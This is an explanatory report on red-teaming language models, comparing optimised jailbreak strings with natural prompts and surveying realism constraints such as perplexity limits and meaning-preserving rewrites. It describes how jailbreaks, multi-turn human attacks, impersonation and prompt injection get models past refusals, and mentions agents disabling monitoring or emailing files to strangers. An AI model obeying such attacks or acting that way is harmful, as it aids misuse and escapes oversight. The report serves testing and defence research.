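# Realistic prompts versus adversarial jailbreaks in red-teaming AI models

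## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and natural prompts

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately searching for inputs that make the model do harm, usually so that its developer can fix the problem before release. These searches can find very different kinds of input. In 2023, a computer program generated a meaningless string of characters that, when added to a request a chatbot would normally refuse, got the chatbot to answer. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that was asked to list the drawbacks of Paris and warned the would-be tourist about "aggressive migrants". No user would type the string by accident, but many people might ask the question about Paris, and hardly any of them would be trying to make the model misbehave.

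The official definition of red-teaming covers both realistic prompts and adversarial jailbreaks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes red-teaming as a structured testing effort that often uses adversarial methods, and includes unforeseen bad behaviour as well as the risks of misuse. Researchers tend to use the word more narrowly. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes red-teaming as simulating malicious scenarios to find a system's weak points.

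The narrower sense of "red-teaming" comes from the military, where planners used red teams, groups told to think like the enemy, to find weaknesses in their own plans. Computer security specialists later borrowed the practice for simulated break-ins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that this history still leads testers to treat harm as something a hostile actor inflicts, and to pay less attention to the harms ordinary people encounter in everyday use.

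Red-teaming practice varies a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions amount to little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others name a single risk area and divide it into subcategories. Some exercises last thirty minutes and others two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same class of harm may give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

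### The basic terms

The target model is the AI model under test. In an exercise on an airline's chatbot, it is the model that writes the chatbot's replies. Its settings matter too, because a result for one configuration may not hold for another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts the developer's standing instructions to the model and the amount of randomness in its answers as part of the target.

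A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If a model declines to explain how to make a poison, and someone reworks the request until the model complies, the reworked request is a jailbreak. The question about Paris is a natural prompt, an input that a real user could plausibly send in ordinary use. It is not a jailbreak because it asks for nothing that the model ought to refuse.

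A judge then decides whether the reply counts as harmful. People can do this, but in large tests a program usually does, and in this report "judge" means an AI model that scores the result. Lin and colleagues mention cruder tests that score an attack by looking for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry". Such a test counts any reply without one of these phrases as a success for the attacker, even a rambling, useless answer to the poison request. It also could not tell the hostile reply about Paris from a harmless one, since neither contains a refusal.

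The judge's verdicts are used to calculate the attack success rate, the most quoted number in the field. It is the share of attempted harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, so an attack that gets such answers to 40 requests out of 100 has a rate of 40%. The rate depends on how the test is run. For example, one team may allow a single try per request, while another may make many tries and keep the best. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such figures are often not comparable.

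Even the wording of the red-teaming instructions affects the attack success rate. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks on five target models, varying only the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its search method fixed. Instructions that included examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with lower ones.

Attack success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone sends the input. The deployment distribution does: it is the range of inputs a released model receives, each weighted by how often it occurs. A travel chatbot, for example, regularly receives questions about Paris but almost no optimised attack strings.

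A hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for the drawbacks of a city, and one reply in 100 to such queries is hostile. This 1-in-100 chance is an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour being tested for. A fixed test of 1,000 queries would most likely contain no such query, but a service handling 100 million queries a day would send about 100 hostile replies. Rahn and colleagues argue, without using numbers, that a type of query will produce failures after release if it makes up even a small fraction of traffic but often draws bad replies, or if it is very common but rarely draws them.

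Propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model that writes sexist jokes on request shows an ability. When Rahn and colleagues asked one model for funny names for women's courses, without requesting sexism, it suggested "Wine and Whine: Advanced Venting Techniques", which is evidence of a propensity. Jailbreaks are mostly evidence of ability. They show that harmful material is still in the model and that some input will elicit it, but they provide much less evidence about how the model treats people who never sought that material.

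### What adversarial optimisation does

The meaningless string of 2023 came from adversarial optimisation, an automated search that changes an input step by step to make a chosen bad output more likely. Lin and colleagues describe automated red-teaming in general as a search problem with three parts: the space of candidate inputs, the goal, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. The first two matter most for realism.

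Take the goal first. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and searched for text to add after it. Write *q* for the request, *x* for the added text and *y* for the opening of a reply that agrees to help. The search looks for the *x* that makes

p(*y* | *q*, *x*)

as large as possible, where p is the probability that the target model gives to *y* after reading *q* and *x*. The target is only the opening of the reply because a model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on and supply the rest.

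The expression doesn't constrain what *x* looks like, so a candidate that raises the probability even slightly beats one that doesn't, whether it reads as a sentence or as noise. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are about 10^90 possible strings, and only a vanishingly small share would pass for something a person wrote. A search that isn't rewarded for producing readable text will soon stop producing it. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, Rando and Vaiter (2026) found strings that contained no request but still drew harmful replies from several small open models. The models assigned those strings extremely low probability. The paper distinguishes its question from that of audits that look for realistic failures.

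Testers who want readable prompts have to design the attack to produce them. NIST notes that an attack can include an extra constraint, such as sufficiently low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Testers can also have a language model write the candidate prompts, since its output is usually fluent. Neither method guarantees a natural prompt, because many jailbreaks are grammatical and easy to read, but nobody would send them except to get around a refusal.

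Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, and can use them to calculate which small changes to the input look promising before trying them. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can learn only by sending inputs and seeing what comes back. Some services return probabilities along with the text, and others return only the text. In a common automated setup that needs only the ability to send queries, an attacker model proposes inputs, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply so that the attacker can improve.

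Keeping a model's weights secret does not reliably protect it from these attacks. Zou and colleagues ran their search on small open models, then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The strings often worked there too, an effect called transfer.

### How the two lines of work came apart

All the work in this history from before 2025 concerns models that developers have long since replaced. Its success rates are not evidence about current models, though its ideas are less outdated.

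In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues still combined realistic and adversarial testing in one paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They wanted to find harmful replies without paying people to write every test by hand, so they had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, then picked out the bad replies. They required well-formed natural language because they wanted to find failures that users might actually meet, and they explicitly set aside the "nonsensical character sequences" that earlier search methods had produced. But they also wanted difficult questions that could stand in for those of hostile users, and they opened the paper with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users had goaded into racist posts.

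Perez and colleagues' results show that the two aims conflict. In their simplest method, they asked the question-writing model for a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million of them. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 (3.7%). They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. To stop it from settling on a single successful question, they added a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before this training.

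With a weak penalty, the share of offensive replies rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A person might ask any one of these questions, but the set as a whole looks nothing like the questions users ask in a day, so the 40% is not an estimate of how often users would have received an offensive reply.

The 3.7% is not quite such an estimate either, though it comes closer. Perez and colleagues wrote that if no generated question had drawn a harmful reply, that would have been evidence of low risk on the distribution they had tested. They also warned that the model that generated the questions was biased, so a failure seen on only a few of them might be more common after release.

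Other early work relied on human testers. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared three model sizes and four model types, from a plain language model to one trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The phrase "make the AI behave badly" comes from its instructions to testers.

The optimised jailbreaks of 2023 dropped the requirement of natural language, which made them much more powerful. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Claude. The problem had a clear goal and a score that anyone could try to beat, and research on it grew quickly. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, the monthly count of red-teaming papers, including those on defences and benchmarks as well as attacks, rose from 9 in July 2023 to 57 in February 2024.

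*GPT-Red* (2026) continues that line of work with an attacker model trained by self-play, which here means that it improves by repeatedly attacking other models. In a test against a working AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), the attacker achieved all three of its assigned goals despite incomplete knowledge of the agent's underlying model and software.

The search for natural failures picked up again in 2025, partly out of dissatisfaction with earlier work. That April, *Project* (Roger, 2025), a short research proposal, divided the field into "no-holds-barred" searches and attempts to stay close to realistic settings. Other researchers that year trained models to write prompts that elicit disturbing behaviour, such as encouraging a user to self-harm. Rahn and colleagues object that those searches still tuned individual prompts, so the results depended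 on exact wording that later users were unlikely to repeat. Their own search in 2026 looked for whole types of query, such as requests for numbered lists of the drawbacks of Paris.

The two approaches now answer separate questions. Jailbreak testing checks whether any input can break the model. A single working string proves that one can, and even a strange string is a risk because an attacker can copy and paste it. Showing that no input can break the model is much harder. NIST cautions that tests may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

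How often a model breaks in real use depends as much on what people send as on how the model replies, so we can learn little about that rate from one example. If we could show that no input breaks a model, we would know that real use can't break it, but nobody is able to show that. In practice, a search for jailbreaks works through a list of requests that the model should refuse, so it leaves out ordinary prompts such as a tourist's question about Paris.

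## Deciding whether to test against attackers or ordinary users

In red-teaming, "adversarial" can mean that the user wants the harm, or that someone found the prompt's wording by searching for whatever would break the model. The attack strings of 2023 were adversarial in both senses, because a person who wanted a forbidden answer added text that a program had computed. But people also ask for harmful help in plain words, and a program can search for failures among questions from people who want no harm.

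Testers need to distinguish intent from wording because they are relevant to different risks. Misuse is harm that a user deliberately pursues with the model's help. Accidental harm is unintended harm from ordinary use. Misaligned action is harm that the model initiates against the wishes of its user and developer, usually while working as an agent.

### Four combinations of intent and wording

Jailbreak research mostly studies prompts that combine a harmful aim with wording found by searching for what gets a model to comply, such as when someone who wants a poison recipe pastes in an optimised string. Such tests are relevant to misuse by people who will put effort into finding that wording or can copy it from someone who did.

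Many people with harmful aims just write to the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker posed as a contestant in a hacking competition, got a useful answer, and kept up the pretence for several weeks. Some requests don't need a pretence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on covert influence operations. Editing a report is office work, and only the report's subject makes it part of something harmful. A test built on computed strings would reveal very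 little about this kind of misuse.

The tourist's question about Paris is innocent and plainly worded, and the hostile reply is accidental harm. Such harm can be much worse than an insult. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) imagine an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent who unintentionally produces a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. An innocent request can also lead to a misaligned action, for example if an agent switches off a monitoring program to finish a routine job sooner.

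The wording of an innocent request can also come from an automated search. Suppose a tester asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices, and has a program try millions of sets of file names until the agent emails the folder to a stranger. Nobody in the scenario wants harm, and every file name looks plausible. The tester has learned that the model can take a misaligned action, but not whether it ever will in a real office, because those names may never appear together in a real folder.

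Search doesn't always have this drawback. Rahn and colleagues search over types of query, and other users are likely to send queries of those types too.

Agents may read text supplied by someone other than the user, so testers should consider the intent of whoever supplied it. For example, a user may innocently ask an agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has planted instructions, a method called prompt injection. The user's request is a natural prompt, but testers should treat the planted text as an attack.

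### Roger's complaint about both kinds of search

In an April 2025 research proposal about benign users, Roger criticised both of the usual ways of looking for bad behaviour. Searches that allow any input do find ones that work. People are very good at making models do things that developers trained them never to do, such as helping to build bioweapons. But Roger called this work "basically useless" for understanding more natural failures. When testers can send anything, their successes provide almost no evidence about what happens to users who aren't trying to cause bad behaviour.

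The alternative is to write natural-looking situations by hand. Roger's examples are the scenarios Apollo Research builds to test for scheming, in which a model might secretly work against its users, and the odd model behaviour that people post on Twitter. Such cases are closer to what matters, but there is no agreed measure of how natural they are. One tester's scenario may hint at the bad behaviour much more heavily than another's, and nobody can quantify the difference. Researchers therefore can't compare two methods, hold a contest for the most natural failure, or improve a method step by step. They also can't settle arguments about whether an example was cherry-picked.

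Jailbreak researchers already had a common score, the attack success rate. Roger wanted one for natural failures, and suggested measuring how selective a tester had to be among simulated user inputs to find a failure. Roger also expected that training a model against failures found this way would generalise better than training it against optimised strings. Roger's note is a proposal with no results, so this expectation is untested there.

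The complaint that unlimited search is "basically useless" applies only to people who want to know about benign users. A developer worried about malicious users has good reasons to search without limits.

### The case for searching without limits

One reason to test against attackers is that some real attackers are capable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The people behind them ranged from suspected state-sponsored groups to lone individuals. Anthropic presents these as its most notable cases, not as typical misuse, but safeguards have to work in such cases too.

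An attack also needs to be found only once, because others can then copy it without the skill or time it took to find. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and each is a template that others can apply to new requests.

For the same reason, the rarity of a dangerous input offers little protection. Ian Goodfellow made this point in 2018 about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, typically images altered to fool an image classifier. Goodfellow co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) but disagreed with the others on how to count errors and set out a separate view. When nobody is attacking, the frequency of errors is what matters. For security, Goodfellow argued, it matters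 more whether errors are easy to find, shared by different models, and repeatable. The inputs that one simple attack produces may make up a zero share of all possible inputs, yet an attacker who knows the method can find one nearly every time.

Finally, some claims are about the worst case. A developer who says that nobody can get weapons advice from a model is making a claim about every possible input, and a search that skips the strange ones can't test it. Weak searches have misled people before. Gilmer and colleagues list three papers which together showed that 18 published defences for image classifiers were less robust than their inventors had reported. The inventors had concluded that their models were safe because an attack failed, but a better attack would have succeeded.

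A safety claim also has to hold against future attackers. A jailbreak that takes a specialist a month today may take an AI agent an afternoon next year. Testers who cover only what attackers do now will have to keep repeating their tests.

### Matching the attacker's assumed powers to real ones

A worst-case search still needs some account of what the attacker can do, and the field of adversarial examples is a warning about choosing that account for convenience. Most defence papers used the same rules. Take a random image *x* with correct label *y*, let the attacker add a change δ of size less than ε, and find the change that does the most damage:

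δ\* = argmax L(*x* + δ, *y*), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

Here L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The score is the share of images the model gets wrong after the change. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of which presented the small changes as a security threat. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make a change too small for a person to notice, and couldn't find one.

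Their best-known example is the stop sign. Several papers had imagined an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. That takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. Attackers choose the easiest route to their goal, which often has nothing to do with machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and to justify them by reference to at least one real system. The available actions vary widely between attackers. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers don't mind, but has to leave the fight watchable. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

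Much like a spammer, someone jailbreaking a chatbot can use any wording that gets the result they want, such as a poison recipe. Usually no person will read the prompt and become suspicious, so a realistic attacker has no particular reason to make it sound natural. Testers who require natural wording in a test of misuse need a reason for it, such as a filter that blocks improbable text.

Defences built for the wrong attacker can fail against very crude attacks. In 2018, the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it under the usual rules. Gilmer and colleagues caused an error in a median of six tries by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model's internals. They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many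 defences against small changes made this attack easier because they made ordinary mistakes more common.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, applied the argument to working security systems. They asked a security company for the web pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022, which numbered 9,174. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 before they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks included blurred logos (23 pages), cropping (20) and altered company names (25), and phishers had been using some of them for decades. None appeared to have been produced using gradients, the calculations that guide white-box attacks.

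They also described Facebook's spam detection, which had four layers. Researchers usually attack the classifier that judges content, but this was the last layer. The earlier ones looked for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A search that sends thousands of queries to the classifier would probably be caught by the first layer, and a blocked spammer couldn't easily tell which layer was responsible. Chatbot providers also ban accounts, so a black-box search that needs thousands of queries may be less of a threat in practice than its success rate suggests. An attacker can get around this by searching on an open model and hoping the result transfers.

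Query counts can also understate the effort behind an attack. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days. For most attackers, the time saved would outweigh the extra queries.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still uses this argument to claim that costly protection against gradient attacks brings little benefit in network intrusion detection systems. But the argument is weaker than its slogan suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they couldn't be certain how the phishing pages were made without asking the attackers. Attackers may also be able to run a similar but less guided search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection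 by assuming an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

Real attackers have since started to run automated searches. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until they no longer did. The group was evading virus scanners rather than a chatbot's refusals, and the account describes no use of gradients. But part of the 2022 argument was that attackers guess because searching takes too much effort, and AI agents have reduced that effort.

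### What people who attack chatbots actually do

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the best public collection of users' own jailbreaks. The researchers searched two large sets of logged conversations between chatbots and members of the public, who had not been told to jailbreak them. From the conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, they kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that also drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, and merging near-duplicates left about 5,700 distinct tactics.

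The tactics were tricks of style, format, genre and context. The average prompt in the collection combined more than six of them, while prompts from three automated methods that write readable jailbreaks averaged between four and five. The researchers also compared the perplexity of different kinds of attack, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, on open models. Optimised strings had perplexities between about 2,300 and 4,300, while readable attacks stayed below 14. A filter that blocks improbable text would therefore stop the strings and miss nearly everything users wrote themselves. The collection can't show how common jailbreaking is, because the researchers selected for prompts that worked on a weak model.

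Recruited attackers also favour tricks written in ordinary language. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the adversarial conversations used impersonation or a fictional scenario, and some participants succeeded by simply asking.

Skilled people can find failures that automated attacks miss. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences on a small open model. The red-teamers used a chat window, without access to the model's internals, and each had up to 30 minutes and unlimited turns per harmful request. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and counted a request as a success for automation if any of the six worked.

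| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |

In its developers' own tests, automated attacks had a 0% success rate against the fourth defence, CYGNET, but the human team broke it on 70.4% of requests. It had looked stronger than RR but was weaker against people. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates too closely, because the people could hold a conversation and most of the automated attacks had a single turn. That difference is itself informative, because two of the automated attacks had full access to the model's weights, which no user of a chat window has, and still did worse than people who could follow up on a reply. An "unrestricted" search that allows only one message per attempt leaves out much of what an attacker can do.

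Natural wording can get past safety training too, even when nobody has designed it to. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to generate about 1,000 related questions for each of 100 harmful requests. The generating models were not told to defeat refusals and got no feedback from the target model. For 82 of the 100 requests, at least one related question reliably drew a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with 41 for simple paraphrases.

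Most of the individual questions failed. On GPT-4o, a later model, an average of 36 of the 1,000 questions for each request got a harmful answer. At least one question worked for 89% of the requests, but 100 or more worked for only 8%. The high headline figures partly reflect the thousand tries, which are realistic for a determined attacker with a script but not for someone who asks once.

Addepalli and colleagues present their questions as the kind that models are likely to receive in typical use. That may be true of the wording, since a judge model rated the questions more natural than the prompts of several existing attacks for 96% of the requests. But every question derives from a list of topics such as fraud, malware and physical harm, and a tester can't know for certain from a prompt's natural wording what kind of person sent it. The experiment is evidence about misuse by people who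 write normally, and its results aren't a failure rate for ordinary users.

These experiments, too, used models that developers have since replaced. Evidence of misuse after release is more recent, but it comes from the companies that run the models. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for some of the rise. About 69% of the accounts sought help developing attack tools, and 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

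OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who add AI to their existing workflows and increasingly use several companies' models for one project. A test that sends one flagrantly harmful request to one model doesn't resemble this pattern of use. Each model may receive only a small part of the work, and that part may look harmless.

Company reports have a blind spot similar to the phishing study's, because they describe only the misuse that the company noticed. Their many plain-language cases show that plain language can be enough for attackers, but don't prove that nobody uses optimised strings.

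### Which decision needs which search

Both kinds of search need limits, which should depend on who would supply the input. Attackers are limited by money, skill, access and patience, and will send something absurd if it works, while ordinary users are limited by what they would think to ask. Testers can therefore start by asking whether anyone gains from finding the input. If someone does, the search should cover whatever that person could find or copy; otherwise, it should cover only what people send anyway.

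| Decision | Search | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to claim that nobody can obtain a certain kind of help | Anything an attacker could send now or soon, including optimised strings and long conversations with skilled people | One attack that works repeatedly |
| Which attacks to defend against first | Attacks within reach of known attackers, starting from user logs and misuse reports | A cheap attack on something attackers want |
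| Whether the model is safe for ordinary users | Natural prompts without harmful intent | Failures that are common enough, or bad enough, given how often people send such prompts |
| Whether an agent will do harm that nobody asked for | Ordinary jobs in realistic surroundings | A harmful action that the situation could plausibly produce again |

An unrestricted search can still help with the questions about ordinary users and agents, because it can reveal bad behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Testers can then try to reproduce that behaviour with natural prompts. Until they do, they have no basis for saying how often it will happen. They also need to measure how well deliberately difficult prompts predict failures after release.

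Sometimes a developer has to trade one kind of safety against another. A model that refuses more requests may resist attackers better and serve ordinary users worse. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison from the image literature that treats this as a question of how often attackers turn up. Let *p* be the share of inputs that come from attackers. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by *a* and lowers it on attacks by *b*. The defence reduces errors overall when

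*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a defence causes one extra error per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents 19 errors per 100 attacks, it reduces the total number of errors once attackers send more than 5% of the inputs. In a comparison presented by Gilmer and colleagues, the threshold for one defence was 7.1%, and a second defence was never the best choice, whatever share of the inputs came from attackers.

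Few chatbots can have close to 5% of their traffic coming from skilled attackers. But the formula weights all errors equally, and a needless refusal is less harmful than real help with a weapon. If a successful attack does *k* times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to *a* / (*a* + *kb*). With *k* at 1,000, the defence in the example is worthwhile if attackers send at least one input in 19,000. For the gravest kinds of misuse, developers therefore have reason to search without limits even if attackers are very rare. For an insulting answer about Paris, *k* is close to 1, so what ordinary people type matters far more.

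## Defining what counts as a realistic prompt

Testers who want to learn about ordinary users need a realism constraint, a rule that admits only inputs that resemble real use or are likely to arise in it. Researchers have proposed several such rules, but all of them admit some prompts that nobody would send and exclude some that people send every day.

### Likely text

The easiest rule to automate is a limit on perplexity. To calculate it, a language model goes through the text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

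perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely options at each step. Predictable text has low perplexity.

A prompt's perplexity depends heavily on which model is used to measure it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. Real users' messages had a perplexity of 98.3 under the general-purpose model they started from and 5.6 under UserLM-8b. A perplexity limit of 50 would exclude much of what those users wrote if testers used the general-purpose model, and far less if they used UserLM-8b.

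Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, avoided this problem by using a much simpler model that doesn't depend on any chatbot. They counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of a token is roughly the number of times it followed the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurred. Anyone can look up which pair made a prompt improbable. A prompt passes if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in every stretch of eight tokens. The limit is so high because a model that uses only the previous token predicts poorly, and because the researchers wanted 99.9% of normal text to pass.

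The filter blocked almost all the strings from searches that ignored it. The researchers then restricted the searches to candidates that would pass. Across ten open models, the strongest search still got harmful answers to 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. Attacks in which a language model rewrites the request fluently averaged 13%. A stricter limit held the strongest search to about 25% on one older model, but it would also reject 5% of normal text.

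A perplexity limit of this kind admits text that no user would write, since common pairs of tokens can follow one another without making a sentence. It also excludes text that people write. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from English, their filter rejected 29% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, but only 0.3% of the originals. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics cause similar trouble because they tend to have high perplexity. A programmer who pastes in an error log is an ordinary user, and a test of coding help that leaves out such users isn't realistic. These mistakes matter less when the goal is to compare jailbreak methods on equal terms, as it was for Boreiko and colleagues.

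### Prompts that look realistic to a judge

Testers can instead ask a person or an AI model whether a prompt looks like something a user would send. Unlike a perplexity limit, a judge can recognise that an error log is improbable text but a normal thing to paste into a chat.

Naous and colleagues used a commercial detector of AI-written text to judge how natural their simulated users sounded. On average, it gave real users' messages a 90% chance of being human-written, UserLM-8b's messages 80%, and GPT-4o's messages 3%. The researchers had told GPT-4o to act as a user, keep its messages short and make occasional typos, so asking a chatbot to write like a user may not be enough to produce prompts that look real.

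But a detector like this estimates who wrote a prompt, which isn't quite what testers need to know. It would probably accept a jailbreak written by a person and reject an innocent question polished with AI. It also needs a fair amount of text. Naous and colleagues gave it messages of 50 to 200 tokens, and many real prompts are shorter.

A tester could ask the judge how realistic a test is, or show the judge a test beside a real conversation and calculate a realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the test as the real one. Either way, the judge sees only the prompt that the search selected, not the thousands or billions it discarded.

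### Prompts close to a known prompt

Another approach starts from prompts that the tester already has and allows only small changes. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let *P* be a reference prompt, *T*(*P*) the changed version, *M* the target model and *R* a score for how harmful the reply is. The search looks for the method of changing prompts, *T*, that will

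maximise E[ *R*(*P*, *M*(*T*(*P*))) ], subject to dist(*P*, *T*(*P*)) ≤ ε for every *P*

E is the average over all the reference prompts, and ε is the largest change allowed. To measure closeness, the researchers turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Their method shifts the embedding a short distance and converts the result back into text.

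Nöther and colleagues argue that a benign user is more likely to come across a failure that lies close to a reference prompt. Developers can also use the method to find which topics are fragile. On Vicuna-7b, an old open model, small changes to a prompt often produced harmful replies about controversial and adult subjects but seldom about self-harm, terrorism or privacy.

How realistic the results are depends largely on the reference prompts. Nöther and colleagues took one set from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise, where people were trying to get harmful replies, and a slightly altered hostile prompt is usually still hostile. Their other set represented benign users, but an AI model had written its instructions. The rule also excludes every natural prompt that isn't near a reference prompt, including ones nobody thought of.

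Even a small neighbourhood can contain a huge number of prompts. If a request has ten words that could each be swapped for any of four synonyms, there are 5^10 versions of it, or nearly ten million. If a search tries them all and finds one that makes the model fail, that prompt is very close to the original, but perhaps nobody will ever type it. Most of the prompts that Nöther and colleagues found contained a typo, a grammatical mistake, or unrelated words or characters. They reasonably say that models should cope with such errors, but people who make typos don't select the ones that cause failures, as a search does.

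The researchers also had to set ε by hand. With larger values, they found more harmful replies, but the changed prompts were less likely to keep the original intent.

### Fluent prompts with the same meaning

Researchers who study hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model, often use a stricter rule. The new prompt has to mean the same as the original and read fluently. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *REALISTA*, look for the rewritten question *x* that will

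minimise L(*f*(*x*), *y*\*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ ε and *x* ∈ *X*

Here *x*₀ is the original question, *f*(*x*) is the target model's answer, and *y*\* is the wrong answer the search is meant to produce. L measures how far *f*(*x*) is from *y*\*, *d* measures the change in meaning, and *X* is the set of fluent, human-like prompts. In the paper's example, a model correctly simplifies (2 + 5)² − 42 to 7, but answers 16 when the same calculation is written in words.

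Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the correct answer unchanged, which makes failures easy to recognise. Liang and colleagues tested exam questions on two commercial models, with 30 attempts at each question. GPT-5-Mini hallucinated at least once on 2.0% of the questions in their original wording and on 20.7% when a search could reword them. For GPT-5-Nano, the figures were 4.0% and 23.6%.

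Someone still has to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, require each version to entail the other and use an AI judge to check this. Two people who repeated some of the judge's checks agreed with it fairly well, with kappa scores of 0.68 and 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Liang and colleagues also had two people check a sample. Among the prompts from an earlier method, one person found no changes in meaning, while the other found changes in about 11%.

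Sharma and colleagues measured fluency but didn't require it, so the rule allows some very strange prompts. Searches that replaced single words produced queries with perplexities as high as 13,379, and the researchers say people are unlikely to use such queries. The method that usually worked best on open models left the question unchanged and added up to three unrelated tokens at the end. Sharma and colleagues counted this as preserving the meaning because the extra tokens don't add any. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token endings, and a user has no reason to add any of them.

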